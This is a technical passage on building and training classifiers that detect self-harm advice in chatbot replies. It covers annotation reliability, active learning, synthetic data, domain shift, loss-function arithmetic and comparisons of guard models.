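OpenAI also checked for wrong labels already in the training data. The team split the data in half and trained a separate model on each half. Each model then scored the half it hadn't trained on, since a model may reproduce a wrong label it has learned. When a model's prediction contradicted a label, the team flagged the text, and people audited a random portion of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of the audited texts had wrong labels, annotators relabelled the entire flagged set.

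The 30% rule directs effort to the texts most likely to be wrong, but it leaves some errors in place. If the check flagged 400 texts and the audit suggested that a quarter had wrong labels, the set would not be relabelled, and roughly 100 errors would remain. If annotators consistently label one kind of harmful reply as harmless, both halves contain the same mistake, so both models learn it and their predictions match the wrong labels.

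### Crowdworkers and experts

Crowdworkers are cheaper and easier to find than clinicians, so developers need to know how much accuracy they lose by using them. Besides their four experts, Shing and colleagues hired crowdworkers through an online platform. They accepted only people who had good records and answered seven clear test cases correctly, and gave them the longer instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for more than two annotators. The experts averaged 0.812 and the crowdworkers scored 0.554. By convention, labels need a score of at least 0.8 to be considered reliable.

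The crowdworkers' combined label matched the experts' for 123 of the 245 users, overestimated the risk for 84 and underestimated it for 38. The crowd gave a higher rating to more than half of the users whom experts considered low-risk. It recognised 34 of the 44 users at severe risk and put two of the others in the lowest two levels. Those errors might be tolerable when choosing posts for an expert to read next, but the labels would be poor for training a classifier to judge severity.

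Raters didn't show that caution with chatbot conversations, at least in the data that Aroyo and colleagues collected. The researchers compared the majority label from their 104 raters with a label from one of Google's trust-and-safety specialists, which five other specialists had verified. The two labels differed for 34% of conversations. Of all conversations, 30% were labelled unsafe only by the specialist, and 4% only by the crowd.

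The specialists aren't clinicians, and they write the guidelines that raters follow, so part of the gap may reflect the specialists' knowledge of company policy. The conversations also covered topics other than self-harm, including racism, politics and misinformation. Neither study measured how well crowdworkers label self-harm advice from a chatbot. The two studies also found errors in opposite directions, so neither gives developers a safe rule for correcting crowd labels.

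Aroyo and colleagues also examined whether agreement depends on who the raters are. They recruited raters across age, gender and ethnic groups and found that agreement differed between ethnic groups. Which group agreed most depended on the measure, with Latine raters highest on one and white raters highest on two others. Their firmer finding is that a diverse group disagrees a lot, which makes it harder to treat any single label as correct.

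Clinicians also disagree about which replies are desirable. In a review reported in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 chatbot replies to difficult conversations about suicide, severe mental illness and emotional reliance on AI, and agreed 71–77% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give a kappa or a separate figure for suicide. If clinicians found half of the replies desirable, that agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.42 to 0.54.

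The BeaverTails annotators, who had no clinical training, agreed with each other 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe. Their higher agreement does not show that they were better judges than the clinicians, because they had spent months learning one research team's rules, while the clinicians were judging what a good reply would be in conversations that OpenAI had picked for their difficulty. When the BeaverTails annotators ranked replies by harmlessness, their agreement fell to 61%.

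High agreement shows that people are applying the same rule, but the rule may still be a bad one. Clinicians are most useful for writing the rule and for answering questions where their judgement changes the answer, such as whether a reply reinforces a user's despair. Trained crowdworkers can probably handle a narrower question, such as whether a reply contains usable instructions, if someone with clinical knowledge audits the harder cases.

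### Labels from language models

Because expert time is scarce, many researchers now have language models do some of the labelling. Byun and colleagues had clinicians label 600 posts for testing models and another 420 for development. After the training rounds, a single clinician labelled each post. For training data, they had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label each post, and used the label set on which at least two of the models agreed. This produced 4,181 labelled posts. They discarded another 106 on which all three models differed.

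They tested the vote on the 600 clinician-labelled posts before relying on it. It matched the clinicians' labels exactly for 84.5% of posts, a small improvement on the 82.2% for Claude, the best single model on that measure. If the models made mistakes independently, the vote would have reached about 90%, so they must often make the same mistakes. In one post about anxiety over medication, the writer briefly mentioned having been afraid of harming themselves. The clinicians labelled it as no crisis, but GPT-5 and Claude both labelled it as past self-harm, so the majority label was wrong.

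The test may also slightly overstate the models' performance. A psychologist reviewed the 131 of 600 posts where the clinicians' original label differed from the outputs of GPT and Claude, and could change the label. This review probably corrected some errors, but it didn't cover mistakes that the clinicians shared with the models, and the revisions likely moved the labels closer to the models' answers.

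Keeping only the posts on which all three models agreed would retain 88% of the "no crisis" labels but only 67% of the self-harm labels and 62% of those for active suicidal intent. This would remove many of the examples that a classifier most needs. Commercial models may also refuse to label some text. Gemini's content filter blocked 14 of the 600 test posts, and a developer labelling explicit self-harm advice could well lose more.

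Byun and colleagues' labels describe what is happening to the writer of a post. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) used machine labels for a small guard model that checks both prompts and replies. They had GPT-4.1 add labels to each unsafe example in an existing dataset, WildGuardTrain, for the type of harm and any trick the user had tried to get past the chatbot's safeguards. They call these parts of the training "weakly supervised", meaning the labels are automatic and less trustworthy than careful human ones.

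GLiGuard's published results measure only how well it tells harmful text from harmless text, not how well it identifies the type of harm. GPT-4.1's labels still affect those results, because GLiGuard treats a text as unsafe whenever it predicts any type of harm. If GPT-4.1 tended to miss gentle encouragement of self-harm, or to label it as something else, GLiGuard could learn to do the same.

Ji and colleagues compared how people, GPT-4 and a moderation model trained on their own data judged chatbot replies. The three agreed well on replies from chatbots that were mostly safe, but less well on replies from chatbots that often gave harmful answers. A developer who checks machine labels on ordinary chatbot traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, will therefore overestimate how reliable those labels are. The check has to include plenty of harmful replies labeled by people, preferably before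 they see the machine's answer.

### What the work does to annotators

In January 2023, TIME reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* that workers in Kenya for the outsourcing company Sama had labelled passages for OpenAI that included graphic descriptions of suicide, self-harm and sexual abuse. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. The four workers TIME interviewed said the reading had scarred them mentally, and that the counselling offered was rare and unhelpful. Sama ended the work in February 2022, months ahead of schedule. In July 2023, former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the conditions.

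Ji and colleagues report better terms. Their annotators earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour in 2023, compared with a minimum wage of $3.55 in Beijing, and worked eight-hour days with weekends off. These figures don't show how the work affected the annotators. More than half of the pairs in the dataset were labeled unsafe, so an annotator would have spent much of each working day on harmful material. Aroyo and colleagues warned their raters in a consent form that users had written the conversations to provoke the chatbot. At the median pace of two minutes per conversation, each rater spent nearly 12 hours on them.

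Several practices that improve labels add to this burden. Three people must read a text to give it three labels, and someone must read it again if it fails an audit. Searching for rare harmful examples also exposes annotators to far more of them than ordinary traffic would. Poor conditions can in turn hurt the data. Shing and colleagues lost crowdworkers towards the end of their project and suspect that the long instructions and the test no longer seemed worth the trouble when little paid work remained. They had planned to label 1,097 users but got usable crowd labels for only 865.

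Machine labelling can reduce how much people have to read, particularly of explicit instructions that a model can label easily. The texts left for people are the ambiguous and distressing ones, so each hour of their work will probably be harder, and developers should set shifts, pay and counselling to match.

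## Finding enough examples of rare text

Ordinary traffic contains very little self-harm advice, so developers have to find examples before annotators can label them. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of user prompts. At that rate, annotators would have to label about 2.5 million random texts to collect 1,000 examples. Self-harm advice in chatbot replies is probably even rarer, because a well-trained chatbot refuses most requests for it.

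To get enough examples, developers search their traffic with a model, generate artificial examples, or borrow text from public sources. OpenAI did all three for its first moderation model. In June 2026, it still described its current model's training data as a combination of real-world data, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic text.

### Searching traffic with the current classifier

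Active learning means using the current classifier to choose which texts annotators label next. Even a weak classifier can shorten the search a great deal. One round at OpenAI worked like this:

1. The team took a large random sample of real traffic and masked personal information.
2. The current classifier scored every text in the sample.
3. The team drew texts for labelling in three parallel streams: random texts, texts with a high score in some category, and texts with a score close to 0.5.
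4. Annotators labelled the chosen texts, and the team added them to the training data.
5. The team trained a new classifier on the larger dataset and started again.

The high-scoring stream supplies most of the harmful examples, along with false alarms that training needs to correct. Labels for texts scored near 0.5 add new information because the classifier's predictions are least certain there. The random stream keeps part of the training data similar to real traffic. Markov and colleagues also limited how much any one kind of traffic could dominate. They weighted each group of texts by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another got only 10 times the weight.

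To measure the benefit of active learning, they ran an experiment once with it and once with purely random selection. Each run started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and chose about 2,000 to label.

Self-harm made up 0.09% of the random picks and 1.85% of the active-learning picks, 20.6 times as much. Over three rounds, those rates would produce about 5 self-harm examples from random selection and 111 from active learning. A count as small as 5 makes the exact factor unreliable, but the other seven categories also became 10 to 22 times as common, so the advantage is real. The classifiers trained on active-learning picks also improved more in every category when tested on separate production texts.

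Even with active learning, more than 98% of the chosen texts were unrelated to self-harm. The search covered eight categories, and about 40% of the chosen texts belonged to at least one of them. A developer could spend the whole labelling budget on self-harm alone and would probably find more examples of it.

### Harmful text with a low score

Active learning can miss harmful texts that the current classifier scores near 0. These texts are in neither the high-scoring stream nor the uncertain one, so they can reach annotators only through the random stream.

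Suppose a sample of 500,000 replies contains 200 with self-harm advice. Of these, 150 are explicit and score above 0.4, while the other 50 encourage suicide indirectly and score below 0.05. In each round, the developer chooses 2,000 replies to label: 1,000 with high scores, 500 with scores near 0.5 and 500 at random. The first two groups could include most of the explicit replies in a single round. The random group contains one in every 1,000 replies in the sample, so it would include one of the indirect replies about once every 20 rounds.

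Each round would then add many more explicit examples and almost no indirect ones. Training on explicit replies might raise the scores of some indirect ones enough to bring them into the uncertain stream, but the developer can't count on that. Doubling the random stream to 1,000 replies would cut the wait to 10 rounds but would take up half the labelling budget.

A second model can search the same traffic more cheaply if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Ash has a classifier that checks users' messages for suicidal thoughts and self-injury. The researchers had a separate language model judge 20,000 conversations four times each. Clinicians then reviewed 344 conversations that this model had flagged but the classifier had not, and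 confirmed a risk in 80 of them.

The clinicians found a missed case in about one of every four conversations they read. If those 80 were all the missed cases, finding them by random reading would have taken about 250 conversations per case. But a second model can miss cases too. When clinicians read 600 random conversations, they found only six with any sign of risk. The judge had flagged all six, but with so few cases its true recall could be as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a random sample of this size may not include rare kinds of missed cases. Harmful text is probably rarer in a chatbot's replies than risk is among the users of a mental-health app, so a sample of replies would have to be much larger.

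### Writing examples with a language model

Active learning needs an initial classifier, and Markov and colleagues had trouble finding public data on self-harm to train one. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write the first examples from templates. Each template names the subject and leaves slots that a program fills at random. The slots include the narrator, the narrator's age, when the event happened, the type of text, the quality of the writing, and an unrelated word that must appear in the text. Five narrators, five times, six genres and four levels of writing would give 600 prompts, even without varying the unrelated word.

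People labelled the results, which gave the team enough data to train a first classifier and to teach annotators the task. Some subcategories were still rare after several rounds of active learning, so the team showed the language model a few existing harmful examples of these and had it write more. They checked the new texts for bias by hand and sent them to be labelled, and the classifier improved.

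The sample template in their paper is for a forum post in which someone describes a friend's self-harm. Such a post fits OpenAI's 2022 category but isn't advice. To detect self-harm advice, a developer would need template slots for what the user asked, how the chatbot responded, and whether the response mixes sympathy with encouragement to self-harm. The developer would also need templates for harmless replies on the same subjects.

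Some language models refuse to write this material. *YouthSafe* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting risks to young people who use chatbots, used generated conversations to fill gaps in its real chat data. It found that DeepSeek R1 refused less often than other models on subjects such as self-harm and grooming.

Markov and colleagues also generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones, but adding them to the training data made the classifier worse. They labelled text harmful if the prompt had asked for harmful text, and this time nobody checked the labels. Earlier studies had found that such data helps, but many of them had only a few labelled examples. OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled dataset, and the researchers suspect that errors in the synthetic labels interfered with training.

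*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later project at Microsoft, gives an idea of how wrong such labels can be. The researchers trained classifiers to find eight worrying behaviours in chatbot replies, such as claiming to have emotions or discouraging human relationships, though not self-harm advice. They wrote prompts designed to provoke each behaviour, collected 47,062 replies from several chatbots, and had a language model check every reply for all eight. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive, or about one for every five replies. Assuming that each reply showed the behaviour its prompt was meant to provoke would have mislabelled at least about four in five replies.

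### Synthetic conversations

By 2026, developers were generating whole conversations for training, with one language model playing the user and another the chatbot. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes how the health company Sword Health did this to train a classifier of users' messages. The company wrote about 300 scenarios with help from clinical experts, each specifying the patient's background, way of speaking and level of risk, and how that risk changes during the conversation. The model playing the therapist doesn't see the scenario. A language model also labels every user message five times, and the majority vote decides the label.

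This produced 5,812 labelled messages, 21.3% of them in the self-harm category. In the test set, where psychologists played the patients and other psychologists labelled the messages, the share was only 1.8%. A training set needs plenty of harmful examples, but a classifier trained on this one may learn that self-harm is about 12 times as common as in the test set, so the developer has to recalibrate its scores. (Low base rates also reduce precision.)

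The classifier did well on the psychologists' conversations. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unsafe messages, its larger version flagged 3.1% of the safe ones, compared with 6.6% for a Llama Guard 3 model of the same size. The test contained only about 42 unsafe messages, roughly half of which concerned harm to others. Farinhas and colleagues built their classifier on an existing guard model, Qwen3Guard, which may account for part of its advantage. Still, the result suggests that a classifier trained on synthetic conversations can work on ones that people wrote, at least when those people are psychologists acting as patients.

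*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compares real and synthetic counselling conversations. Real patients expressed neutral, positive and negative emotions, while synthetic patients mostly expressed self-doubt, fear and anxiety. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), synthetic conversations contained too many clinical details, such as the severity of depression, and too few details about the person's life. The emotions in them also changed less from one message to the next. A classifier trained on such text might rely on clinical vocabulary and miss a dangerous reply in a conversation mostly about work or family.

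One remedy is to base the synthetic text on real material. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) uses simulated patients built from 583 real accounts of mental-health problems. For NodeSyn, Rashid and colleagues had a language model search for published documents on each subtopic of self-harm, extract details such as the country and the group affected, and use them to write questions. They found that both these questions and the human-written ones were more implicit than questions the model wrote without sources.

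Both projects produced text for testing chatbots, but the method could also help developers collect harmful replies for training a classifier. One of the four chatbots that Rashid and colleagues tested gave a harmful or risky reply to 2.0% of the generic synthetic questions, 4.8% of the human-written ones and 14.6% of the most detailed NodeSyn questions. At those rates, 1,000 generic questions would produce 20 such replies, and 1,000 NodeSyn questions would produce 146.

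A developer still has to test the finished classifier on real conversations. The simplest classifier that Akpinar and colleagues built had an average precision of 76% on synthetic replies kept back from training, but its precision fell to an estimated 38% on conversations that users of the companion chatbot Replika had posted online. The 38% figure is rough because it is based on only 100 hand-checked flags and covers six of the eight behaviours.

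Role-play may explain other differences on the Replika data. Akpinar and colleagues had excluded requests for role-play and creative writing from their synthetic data, while Replika's replies often contained stage directions for physical actions. A language model used as a judge flagged 27% of the replies for claiming to have a body, mostly in such text, and the trained classifiers flagged fewer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the classifiers were missing real cases or the judge was wrongly flagging fiction. A self-harm classifier could have the same problem if its developer left fiction out of the training data.

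Synthetic test sets can hide such weaknesses. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports AUROC for several guard models on conversations that become risky over time, covering all kinds of harm. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Three guards scored about 1.0 on synthetic conversations, too close together to predict how they would rank on conversations written by people. On those, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and a new model trained only on synthetic data reached 0.919.

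### From public data to real traffic

Public forums contain far more text about self-harm than chatbot traffic does. For example, 104 of the 600 Reddit posts in Byun and colleagues' test set have a self-harm label. But such posts describe the writers' own lives, so they are a different kind of text from a chatbot's replies.

A classifier can fail when the text it is used on differs from the text it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, studied a self-harm detector of the kind that developers train on human text from sources such as social media. These detectors do reasonably well on tests drawn from similar text. When used on language model output, which can be about any subject, they raised so many false alarms that they were almost unusable. Zhang and Ren considered two causes,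 both examples of distribution shift: the wider range of subjects and the switch from human to machine writing.

Markov and colleagues measured how much each kind of training data helped on production text, meaning text from real use of OpenAI's models. They began with about 90,000 labelled public texts, then added 69,000 curated synthetic texts, and finally 60,000 labelled production texts. The table shows the AUPRC for self-harm on production text.

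| Labelled training data | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | 0.063 | 0.281 |
| Public and synthetic text | 0.086 | 0.296 |
| Public, synthetic and production text | 0.621 | 0.632 |

Trained on public text alone, the classifier had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm, which is far too low for filtering replies. That may be better than chance, since random scoring would give an AUPRC about equal to the base rate. Adding the synthetic texts barely helped, although they raised the AUPRC for hate speech from 0.417 to 0.551, probably because many of them targeted hate speech. The team had written templates that applied the same insult to either a group of people or an object such as a blanket, so that the classifier would learn to consider the insult and its target together.

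Adding production text helped by far the most. The number of added examples can't explain the improvement, since the team had added even more synthetic texts with little effect. Public texts were usually short and came from sources like Wikipedia and Twitter, while production texts were much longer and often included worked examples for the model to follow. The traffic dates from before ChatGPT, so the figures would be different today, but a developer with a new kind of product may find a similar gap between public and production text.

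Domain-adversarial training, the method in the last column, is meant to narrow the gap before anyone has labelled production text. A classifier of this kind turns a text into a list of numbers and calculates its scores from the list. If public and production texts produce very different lists, a pattern learned from one may not apply to the other. The method adds a second model, called a critic, that learns to predict from the numbers whether a text is public or from production. Training then adjusts the classifier so that its scores match the labels and its numbers give the critic as little information as possible about the text's source. This leaves the classifier with patterns that indicate harm in both kinds of text. Despite the name, the method doesn't use examples written to fool the classifier.

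The critic needs only the source of each text, so the team could train it on 100,000 production texts without annotators. For self-harm, the method raised the AUPRC from 0.063 to 0.281 with public data and from 0.086 to 0.296 with synthetic data added. Once the team had labelled production text, the gain was only 0.011. This may be due to chance, because a validation set of about 5,500 texts would include only a handful about self-harm if drawn at random. For hate speech, the method lowered the AUPRC in both of the later stages.

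The method is therefore most useful at the start of a project, when the developer has traffic but no labels. An AUPRC of 0.281 is still too low for blocking replies, but at this stage the classifier only has to rank texts well enough for active learning to find the first real examples.

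## Fine-tuning a language model on the labels

Even with active learning, a developer may have only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples of self-harm advice. That is far too little text to teach a model both English and what counts as self-harm advice. Developers therefore start with a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection, and train it further on the labelled examples.

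### From text to a score

A program splits a reply into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. Each layer of the language model then updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. By the last layer, the vector for the word "it" can reflect what "it" refers to. The developer then takes one vector from the last layer that draws on the whole text. This vector, usually written h, contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

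A small added component, called a head, turns h into a score. The simplest head has a weight for every number in h, plus a constant b:

s = w·h + b

p = sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The head computes w·h by multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. The sum s can be any number, and the sigmoid function converts it to a value p between 0 and 1, which is the classifier's score. For example, p is 0.12 when s is −2, 0.5 when s is 0, and 0.88 when s is 2.

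### One training step

The head's weights start out random, so the first scores have nothing to do with self-harm. Training compares each score with the text's label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and measures the error with the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For a harmful text with score p, the loss is −ln p. This is 0.01 if the score is 0.99, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than an uncertain one.

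To reduce the loss, the developer needs its gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as s rises. The loss changes with p at a rate of (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and p changes with s at a rate of p(1 − p). Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient, p − y, which is the score minus the label.

Suppose h = (1, 2), w = (0.5, −0.5) and b = 0. The label is 1, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.1. One update goes as follows:

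1. The sum s is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the score is 0.378 and the loss is 0.974.
2. The gradient with respect to s is 0.378 − 1 = −0.622.
3. Each weight affects s in proportion to the number it multiplies, so the gradients are −0.622 for the first weight, −1.245 for the second and −0.622 for b.
4. The program subtracts a tenth of each gradient. The weights become (0.562, −0.376), and b becomes 0.062.
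5. With the new values, s is about −0.13. The score has risen to 0.468, and the loss has fallen to 0.758.

If the label had been 0, the gradient would have been 0.378 and the update would have lowered the score. A text that scores 0.99 and is labeled harmful produces a gradient of −0.01, which barely changes the weights. If an annotator wrongly labels that text harmless, the gradient is 0.99. A wrong label on an obvious example therefore changes the weights much more than a correct one.

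Fine-tuning also changes the language model's own weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is (p − y)w, or (−0.311, 0.311) in the example, so the loss would fall if the first number in h were larger and the second smaller. The layers compute h afresh for each text, so the program can't adjust it directly. Instead, it uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to h, and then adjusts each weight slightly. Because the model uses the adjusted weights for every text, training on one example of self-harm advice can raise the score of another with different wording. It can also raise the score of a harmless text that looks similar.

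### Batches, epochs and rare examples

In practice, the program averages the gradients from a batch of texts before each update, so one odd text can't move the weights far. OpenAI trained its first moderation model on batches of 256 texts for up to three epochs, or full passes through the training data.

Too many epochs cause overfitting, in which the model memorises training texts and does worse on new ones. Markov and colleagues looked for signs of this by deleting tokens from training texts until the model's score fell below 0.8. The texts shrank from an average of 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the model was mostly reacting to the right words. Some of the other fragments were nearly as long as the original text, which suggested memorisation. There is no standard number of epochs. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard for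 about one, while Zaratiana and colleagues trained the much smaller GLiGuard for 20.

If only one training text in 1,000 is self-harm advice, about 77% of batches of 256 texts contain none, and those updates only train the model to give low scores. Developers can use class weights, which multiply the loss on harmful examples, or upsample by putting several copies of each harmful example in the training data. Ten copies have the same average effect as a weight of ten, but they spread it over more batches instead of concentrating it in a few large updates. Neither method adds information, so a model trained on 50 examples copied twenty times can still memorise those 50.

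### What the score converges to

Suppose the training data contains many replies that the model cannot distinguish, so they all get the same score p, and annotators label a share q of them harmful. Each harmful label contributes a gradient of p − 1, and each harmless one contributes p. The average gradient is q(p − 1) + (1 − q)p = p − q. Training stops moving the score when this average reaches zero, so the ideal score is q, the share of these replies that annotators label harmful.

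This only holds with enough data and a flexible enough model. A model that has memorised its training texts pushes their scores towards 0 or 1 whatever the share is. Zaratiana and colleagues saw overconfident predictions in early experiments and added a term to the loss to discourage them. (Domain-adversarial training also adds a term to the loss.)

Class weights change the result as well. If harmful examples count k times as much as harmless ones, the average gradient is zero at

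p = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

Stepanov and Smechov trained Opir with a weight of 0.7 on labels that apply to a text, which in the usual form of their loss leaves 0.3 for labels that don't. This weighting alone would make 0.5 the ideal score for a text if 30% of its labels were harmful. The weighting can help the model learn a rare category, but the score no longer estimates how likely people are to call a text harmful. The developer has to convert the score back to a probability or choose a threshold that accounts for the weight.

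Adding harmless examples has the opposite effect. When Alibaba's AI team, Qwen (2025), went from equal numbers of safe and unsafe training examples to twice as many safe ones, its guard model, Qwen3Guard, began to pass some borderline texts it had previously flagged. The formula predicts this, since doubling the harmless examples is equivalent to k = 0.5, which lowers an ideal score of 0.6 to 0.43, below a threshold of 0.5.

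### How labelling errors reach the score

Annotators make mistakes, so the share of harmful labels can differ from the share of harmful texts. Let η be the probability that a text truly is self-harm advice under the written definition. Suppose annotators miss harmful text at rate a and wrongly flag harmless text at rate b. A text can then receive a harmful label in two ways:

- It is harmful and the annotator recognises it, with probability (1 − a)η.
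- It is harmless and the annotator wrongly flags it, with probability b(1 − η).

The ideal score is the sum of these, or b + (1 − a − b)η.

If a and b were the same for all texts, the damage would be small. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.02, scores would run from 0.02 to 0.70 instead of from 0 to 1, but the most dangerous texts would still score highest. A developer who knew a and b could recover η by subtracting b from the score and dividing by 1 − a − b.

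Real annotators miss some kinds of text far more often than others. The table is based on the assumption that they miss 10% of explicit or ambiguous cases and 70% of indirect encouragement, and wrongly flag 2% of harmless text.

| Kind of reply | η | a | b | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Ambiguous, harmful half the time | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
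| Indirect encouragement | 1 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The indirect replies are always harmful, but they score below the ambiguous replies, which are harmful only half the time. Any threshold low enough to catch the indirect replies also flags the ambiguous ones.

More labels would not fix this, because the share of indirect replies labelled harmful would still approach 30% rather than 100%. With 100 labelled indirect replies, the share would typically fall within about 5 percentage points of 30%, and with 10,000 it would fall within about half a point. With a majority vote among three annotators, it would approach only 22%.

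If annotators label indirect encouragement of self-harm as harmless, adding more of their labels can make the classifier worse at detecting it. A classifier trained on few indirect replies may score them fairly high because they resemble explicit ones. After training on thousands of indirect replies labelled "harmless", it can learn to give low scores to the ones annotators overlook. To correct this, the developer needs labels from people who recognise indirect encouragement, or instructions that teach the existing annotators to recognise it.

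### A separate head for each category

All the designs below learn from labels in this way, but they differ in speed and in how easily a developer can change the definition.

Markov and colleagues built OpenAI's 2022 classifier from a small GPT model. GPT is a decoder, a language model that generates text and computes each token's vector from only that token and earlier ones. The team replaced the layer that predicts the next token with eight heads, one for each category. Each head passes h through 256 intermediate units before producing a single number, so it can respond to combinations of features that a plain weighted sum would treat separately. To reduce overfitting, the team used dropout, which randomly switched off 10% of the units in the heads at each training step. The learning rate was 0.05, at least 500 times the rates that other developers report for the later models below, so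 anyone reusing it would need to test it first.

The eight heads share one language model, so a single pass over the text gives all eight scores. Because each score comes from a separate sigmoid, a text can score highly for both self-harm and violence. The team tried a single larger head with eight outputs, but separate heads needed fewer weights and kept the categories from interfering with each other.

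On a test set of public text, the model's AUPRC for self-harm was 0.807, second to sexual content among the eight categories. This is one of the few published accuracy figures for self-harm alone, but it is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on chatbot replies. The test used the same 2022 taxonomy as the training data, and that taxonomy covers more than advice. The best figure on production text was only 0.632.

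The design is fast and gives a score that a developer can calibrate. Its main drawback is inflexibility, because the definition of self-harm advice exists only in the labels. If the developer decides that harm-reduction advice should no longer count, annotators have to relabel the affected texts and the developer has to retrain the model.

### Encoders that read the label names

An encoder is a language model that produces a vector for each token in a text and doesn't generate new text. Each vector can depend on the whole text, including later tokens. This suits classification, since a reply's last sentence can change the meaning of its first.

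GLiGuard is a small encoder with 0.3 billion weights. Its input lists the names of the possible labels, each preceded by a marker token, followed by the text. By the last layer, each marker's vector combines information from the label's name and the text, and it serves as h for that label. One shared head scores all the markers, so a single pass covers the overall verdict and 14 categories of harm. During training, Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled the labels and randomly left out 15% of them, so that the model would learn to use the label names instead of memorising their order. They also gave the head a higher learning rate than the encoder because the head started from random weights.

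A developer could in principle add a category to GLiGuard by typing its name. They would first need to check the new label on labelled examples, because Zaratiana and colleagues leave testing the model on other sets of categories to future work.

GLiGuard's main advantage is speed. On texts of 64 tokens, Zaratiana and colleagues measured 26 milliseconds for GLiGuard and 426 for the largest Qwen3Guard, which has eight billion weights. On texts of 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds, so GLiGuard was about seven times as fast. The gap depends partly on the software. Stepanov and Smechov ran Qwen3Guard on vLLM, a program designed to serve language models quickly, and found GLiGuard about three times as fast at 1,024 tokens, with times of 29 and 91 milliseconds.

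The two models' accuracy is harder to compare. Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 82.7 for GLiGuard on four sets of chatbot replies, close to Qwen3Guard's 84.1. They probably took their figures for the larger models from Qwen's own report, since the two match to the decimal. On one of the four sets, SafeRLHF, they show GLiGuard leading Qwen3Guard by 14 points, but when Stepanov and Smechov ran both models on that set themselves, GLiGuard trailed by about 3 points. (Stepanov and Smechov develop a competing encoder, but they had no obvious reason to favour Qwen3Guard.) The two teams may have calculated F1 differently or used different versions of the data, so a developer shouldn't rely on either ranking.

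GLiGuard's score on XSTest may matter more for self-harm. It scored 74.3, compared with 92.1 for Qwen3Guard. XSTest contains harmful questions and harmless ones that resemble dangerous questions. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard sometimes raised false alarms on XSTest because of surface features of the text. A classifier with this weakness might also flag a supportive reply because it mentions suicide.

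Zaratiana and colleagues also inspected some of GLiGuard's errors on users' prompts. In OpenAI's 2022 test set, every missed text they examined was a first-person account of an injury or of self-harm. They consider the "safe" verdict defensible, and it would usually be correct under a definition limited to encouragement and instructions.

Even smaller encoders are available, but they can be much less accurate. The smallest Opir model has about 32 million weights and took 9 milliseconds to process 1,024 tokens. Its average F1 across 12 safety datasets was 0.62, compared with 0.80 for the largest Opir model, which took 26 milliseconds. These averages cover all kinds of harm and include users' prompts, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose on self-harm advice.

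### Guard models that write a verdict

Inan and colleagues instead kept the language model's ability to write when they trained their classifier, Llama Guard. Its prompt contains the categories and their descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. Llama Guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that apply.

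A developer can still get a score, because the model computes a probability for every possible token before it writes one. If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only likely tokens, the probability of "unsafe" is the sigmoid of the difference between the two tokens' sums. This score has the same form as one from a separate head, with the difference between the two tokens' weights in place of w.

The advantage is that the definition is part of the input. Inan and colleagues trained the model to follow the definition by removing categories from the prompt in some examples. They kept the label when they removed only categories that the text didn't violate, and changed it to "safe" when they removed every category that it did violate. A reply with self-harm instructions would be "unsafe" when the prompt listed self-harm and "safe" when it didn't. A developer can therefore get a score for self-harm alone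 by listing only that category. For a new definition, the prompt can also contain two to four examples per category, including harmless texts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

Llama Guard was fine-tuned on very little self-harm text. Its dataset had 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies, but only 96 of the replies belonged to the suicide and self-harm category, compared with 4,292 for criminal planning. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of the data for training, which would leave about 72 self-harm replies for training and 24 for testing. Missing one of those 24 would lower recall by about 4 percentage points. The model's earlier training had given it a good deal of information about the subject, but these examples were its main source for which replies Meta considered unsafe.

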